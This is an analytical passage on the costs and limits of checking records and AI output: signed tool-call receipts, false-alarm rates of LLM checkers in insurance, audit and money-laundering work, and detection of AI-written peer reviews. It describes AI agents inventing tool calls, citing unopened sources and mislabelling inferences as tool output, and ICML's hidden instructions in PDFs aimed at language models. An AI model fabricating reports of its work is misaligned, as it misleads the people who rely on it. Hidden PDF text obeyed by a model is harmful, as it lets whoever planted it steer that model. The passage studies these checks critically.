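| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
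| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% | 72% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of errors overall, wrongly flagged 4% of clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The 91% doesn't match the table, where the average is 87.2% with equal numbers of each type. Both figures are well above the classifier's 68%, and the classifier also wrongly flagged 10% of clean scenarios.

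These were simple errors in artificial examples, and none came from a model trying to avoid detection. The system relies partly on the model to label its statements as tool output or inference. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model. A dishonest model could label every inference as tool output, but it still couldn't produce a receipt for an invented call.

A valid signature doesn't show that the tool's output was correct. If an email search misses half of Alice's messages, the receipt will contain the wrong number. The model can also describe a genuine result misleadingly or draw a bad conclusion from it. An agent could truthfully report that it passed all 500 tests it ran when the tests were too easy to fail, and the receipt would help only if someone looked at the tests.

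The signature also covers less than Basu's description suggests. He says that changing the number of results would invalidate it, but his formula doesn't include that number or the key facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change either without invalidating the signature, and a checker would need the original output to discover the change.

A more basic limitation is that HMAC uses the same key to create and check signatures. The receipts can protect a company from its own AI system, because the company holds the key and the model doesn't. They offer much less protection to a customer who suspects the company, since the company could sign receipts for tests that nobody ran. An outside firm could run the tools and sign the receipts instead, which would help if the customer trusted it more than the company.

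Provenance marks on documents have similar limits. The watermark in *VeriOrigin* can identify an image's source and reveal an altered price, but the garage can put a valid watermark on an invoice for a repair it never did.

### What AI makes cheaper, and what it doesn't

A language model could read the garage's 200 documents, list its suppliers and draft an enquiry to each one about specific orders. It could then match the replies with the invoices, even if the suppliers used different part names. A clerk might need days for the same work. The model has to get the suppliers' contact details from somewhere other than the garage's documents, because the owner could have put his own email address in them and could then answer the enquiries himself.

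Nobody has to answer an enquiry, however well drafted, and a supplier may not want to discuss a customer's orders. The law may also prevent a bank or hospital from answering without the customer's consent, which insurers can often obtain in advance. In *DRN 5824761*, a complaint decided by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, the policy allowed Zurich to share information about fraud with others. The customer disputed Zurich's finding that he had probably broken the policy's fraud condition, and worried that his name was now in fraud databases. Zurich confirmed that it hadn't added him to the industry's fraud register. His concern was reasonable, because a mistaken entry in a shared database could count against an honest customer at other insurers.

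Privacy also gives forgers a plausible excuse for refusing checks. Hospitals have good reasons to keep patient data confidential, so a company that won't name its hospitals may have nothing to hide. An institution can avoid guessing whether a refusal is honest by requiring access before it relies on the record. A journal could insist that an independent auditor see the data and contact a random sample of the hospitals, without publishing their names. An insurer could pay only if it is allowed to ask the garage's suppliers and bank about the repair.

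AI does little to make the source honest. If a supplier's employee takes a bribe to confirm an order that never existed, the program will match the false reply to the false invoice and find no problem. If the insurer also asks the bank about the payment, the forger must corrupt a second source or move real money, which can cost him far more than forging another document.

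## How much of the saving do false alarms and human follow-up take back?

The insurer can't phone the garage's suppliers about every claim, so it uses cheap checks to decide which claims to investigate. Someone then has to look into each flagged record, whose sender may be honest. If 1% of records are forged, the best receipt checker in the 2026 tests would wrongly flag about seven genuine records for each forgery it catches, and the investigations cost far more than running the checker. Ranking flags by risk can cut that cost considerably, and is more reliable than asking a second language model to review them.

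### Seven false alarms for each forgery

When Zhang and colleagues tested models on receipts, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the genuine receipts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 80.7% and wrongly flagged 2.3%. Most institutions receive a far smaller share of fakes than that test contained, so the table applies the same rates to 10,000 records, of which 100 are forged. It assumes that each flag costs $20 to investigate and that the investigation is always correct.

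| | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Forged records caught | 97 | 81 |
| Genuine records wrongly flagged | 693 | 228 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% (one in eight) | 26% (one in four) |
| Total cost of investigations | $15,800 | $6,200 |
| Cost per confirmed forgery | $163 | $76 |

For a recall r, a false-positive rate f, a base rate b and a cost of C per investigation, each confirmed forgery costs

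C × (1 + f(1 − b) / (rb)).

An insurer saves money by paying $163 to reject a false $1,000 invoice, but an employer that pays $76 to reject a fake $50 receipt loses money on that receipt, although the checks may deter other employees. The last few forgeries also cost more than average to find. Sonnet catches an average of 16.5 more forgeries than Gemini but raises 482 more flags, so each additional forgery costs about $584 to find.

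These figures are rough because the test included only 300 genuine receipts. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's false-positive rate runs from 4.4% to 10.0%, which would mean 436 to 990 false alarms. The cost per confirmed forgery depends even more on the base rate. With Sonnet, it is $47 if 5% of records are forged and $1,459 if 0.1% are.

A checker that rarely flags genuine receipts may still be useless on other records. Llama 4 Scout wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the genuine receipts, but it flagged 83.7% of the clean financial statements in *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find accounting errors. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 visible errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements. The other models' false alarms usually contained correct arithmetic. The statements were simplified, so the visible items didn't always add up to the totals, and the models flagged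 the gaps as errors. A clerk who redid the sums would get the same answer as the model, so it would take someone who understood the accounts to recognize the false alarm.

### Twenty ledger entries for each anomaly

*AuditCopilot* compares the standard software tests of company ledgers with other methods on 5,000 artificial journal entries, 50 of them anomalous.

| Checker | Anomalies found | False alarms | Entries reviewed per anomaly found |
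|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | 50 | 942 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10.3 |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 1.3 |

GPT-5-mini halved the false alarms without missing any anomalies, but an auditor would still have to read ten entries to find one anomaly. Isolation Forest, an older method that flags entries that are easy to separate from the rest, did better. So did two small language models, although one of them, Mistral 8B, missed two anomalies.

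Only 50 of the 992 entries flagged by the standard tests were anomalous, a precision of 5%. The paper lists their precision as 0.53, which matches the average of that 5% and the 100% of unflagged entries that were normal. Nearly all unflagged entries are normal in a ledger with so few anomalies, so this kind of average gives even a poor checker a score of about 0.5 or higher. GPT-5-mini's published 0.55 corresponds to an ordinary precision of 9.7%.

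The test was also easier than a real audit. The prompt listed warning signs, such as a posting at a weekend or outside working hours, and instructed the models to mark an entry only if at least two applied. A short program could apply that rule, so the results partly measure how well each model follows instructions.

On 5,000 entries from a real company, Gemma 7B found 256 of 329 anomalies with 32 false alarms, while Isolation Forest found 315 with 719 false alarms. However, nobody knew which entries were really wrong, so the researchers used the standard tests to label them. A model could do well by agreeing with those tests, and any fraud it found that they had missed would have counted as a false alarm.

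### Genuine receipts that look fake

People looking for fakes can raise far more false alarms than the best models do. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, 136 adults without forensic training each judged ten genuine and ten AI-made images of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as photos of damaged cars. They could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". The researchers made the fakes by having GPT-4o describe each genuine photo and giving the description to six image generators. Four language models judged all 1,400 images.

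| | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images called synthetic | 35.8% | 0% |
| Synthetic images caught | 65.4% | 32% to 58% |
| Synthetic images caught from the hardest generator | 48.5% | 1% to 14% |

The models wrongly flagged none of the 200 genuine images, but their true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, the example with 10,000 records would produce about 150 false alarms.

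People did worst on genuine receipts and lists, calling 51.3% of them synthetic (95% confidence interval, 42.4% to 60.1%). They often cited creases, warped paper or badly aligned text, which are normal on printed receipts. The loan reviewers in the study by Ren and colleagues made a similar mistake on seven savings statements. They objected to transactions that looked cropped or backgrounds that looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands.

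People called 70.9% of the fake receipts and lists synthetic, but also 51.3% of the genuine ones, so their verdict multiplies the odds that a receipt is fake by only about 1.4. If 1% of receipts are fake, one that a person calls synthetic has a 1.4% chance of being fake. Half the images were AI-made, and the participants knew that some were, so a clerk who expects few fakes would probably reject fewer genuine receipts.

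An insurer that relied on such judgements would turn down honest claims. Doubts about genuine evidence can also help dishonest people. If the insurer finds a delivery note that contradicts the garage's invoice, the owner can say that AI made the note. The researchers expect parties to legal disputes to exploit such doubts more often.

### Wrongful accusations in peer review

A false alarm about a peer review can lead to a charge of misconduct, which is more serious than the awkward conversation an employee may face over a receipt. Saha and colleagues calculated that a text detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 75,000 reviews at the NeurIPS 2025 conference would produce 75 wrongful accusations, and one that wrongly flagged 3% would produce 2,250.

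The higher figure, 2,250, assumes that every reviewer wrote their own review and then polished it with AI, which many conferences allow. The best detectors wrongly flagged about 3% of such reviews. For reviews written without AI, the developer of the detector Pangram claims an error rate of one in 10,000, which would mean seven or eight false accusations. The choice of AI model also matters, as Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished with GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished with Qwen-3-30B.

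Other detectors are riskier for honest reviewers. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a language model polished 2,100 human reviews and kept every point. The detector MELD flagged almost none of the human reviews it tested, but it flagged 39.5% of the polished ones. Another detector, GigaCheck, flagged 7.7% of the polished reviews.

In 2026 the conference ICML relied on its hidden instructions, not on general text detectors. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid text in the PDF telling any language model to include both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). An honest reviewer is so unlikely to use both phrases by chance that the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.01%. A person also checked every flag. The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who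 had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. The rejections probably also hurt many co-authors who had broken no rule.

This method produces few false accusations but misses many violations. It mainly catches reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste in the answer, and it was publicly known for most of the reviewing period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews, a total that includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI use. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but most violations probably went undetected.

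### Who pays

If forging a record costs $1, the 100 forgeries in the first example cost the forgers $100, while investigating Sonnet's flags costs the institution $15,800. If each of the 693 honest people wrongly flagged spends half an hour finding a bank statement or a better copy of the receipt, they lose about 350 hours in total. The institution doesn't have to compensate them, so it may accept more false alarms than it otherwise would.

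Some checkers create almost as much work as they save. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested models on simulations of how trading strategies would have performed in the past. When asked an open-ended question about the code, the models detected 35 of 48 flawed simulations but raised concerns about 45 of 48 sound ones. Someone has to review and dismiss each of those concerns.

It can take an expert to tell whether a flag is a false alarm. In one trial in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model reported six errors in a document, none of which the researchers had planted. The model may have invented them, or they may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed, and the researchers didn't have an expert check.

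Rising volume makes it harder to investigate everything. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICML, for example, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. According to *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, international guidance already accepts that auditors follow up only some of the entries their software flags.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and works six productive hours a day. Simple rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day, enough work for nearly 30,000 analysts, so a real team could examine only an arbitrary sample. A machine learning system would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough for about 14 analysts, but it isn't designed to find most of the laundering.

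Investigating only a sample of flags can cancel out the benefit of high recall. The next table shows the share of forgeries an institution would confirm if 1% of its records were forged and it investigated 200 flags chosen at random.

| Records received | With Sonnet | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 12% | 26% |
| 40,000 | 6% | 13% |

With a $4,000 penalty, the insurer has to catch about 20% of forged $1,000 invoices to make forgery unprofitable. It reaches that rate with Sonnet at 10,000 records but not at 20,000, and with Gemini at both. An institution with few investigators may therefore deter more forgery by using the checker that misses more forgeries, because its investigators spend less time on honest people.

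### Ranking flags and checking them twice

Investigators can do better than a random sample if they start with the flags most likely to be right. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. During a month of live use by three analysts, the share of alerts that proved right rose from 61% to over 89%. The analysts therefore examined about 1.1 alerts for each real case instead of 1.6. That is a useful saving, but a month is short, and the alert figures don't show how many mules the system missed.

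Language models don't rank alerts well from the alerts alone. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), only 18% of the money-laundering alerts raised by simple rules were right. The rules had an F1 score of 0.29, and a language model working from the alerts alone scored 0.41, lower than older machine learning methods. The model scored 0.59 when it could also retrieve relevant evidence.

Ranking a model's verdicts by its stated confidence can be misleading. In the study of legal evidence, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. Most of those confident mistakes were fakes it accepted as real. When the researchers combined each verdict and its confidence into a single score, GPT-5.1 ranked a fake as more suspicious than a genuine image 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

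Sorting flags by type can also save checking time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI systems scientific papers without planted errors. A panel judged 67% of the leading systems' objections to the mathematics in machine learning papers to be false, compared with 3% of their general objections. An editor with limited time could read the general objections first, although this would leave real mathematical errors until last.

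Ranking can also lead auditors to miss some kinds of anomaly in ledgers. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* used a company ledger of about 280,000 postings in which the researchers had planted five kinds of anomaly. For each of three methods, about 98 of the 100 top-ranked postings were anomalies, but at least 95 of those were postings to accounts the company had never used before. An auditor who checked only those 100 would have seen almost nothing of the other four kinds. Another method found only a third as many anomalies but covered more kinds.

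On a public ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, learning from the auditor's decisions raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. A forger who knows which kinds the review list favours can still choose another kind.

Checking each flag again before passing it on can also save investigators' time. If a $1 check kept 90% of the real forgeries and only 10% of the false alarms, it would cut the cost per confirmed forgery in the Sonnet example from $163 to about $45, but it would lose about ten of the 97 forgeries.

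*AuditCopilot* offers some support for combining methods. When the prompt included Isolation Forest's output, Gemma 7B's false alarms on the company data fell from 1,973 to 32, but its missed anomalies rose from 34 to 73. The size of the drop in false alarms is uncertain because the counts without that output add up to 5,300 entries instead of 5,000.

A second language model may repeat the first one's mistake. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), language models audited the work of other AI agents. They reported no problems in the 7,996 sound cases where no agent had reported one. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 62.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 alleged a defect in 74.7% of the sound cases with a false alarm, compared with 40.4% of the cases that had a real defect.

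A person is more likely than a second model to catch a model's mistakes. In the legal evidence study, the correlation between people's and models' errors was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. People corrected the models' majority verdict on 18.8% of all images, while the models corrected people on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%. But people cost more than models, and on receipts they would add many false alarms. The insurer would probably gain more by having its clerk phone the garage than by having him look at the photo again.
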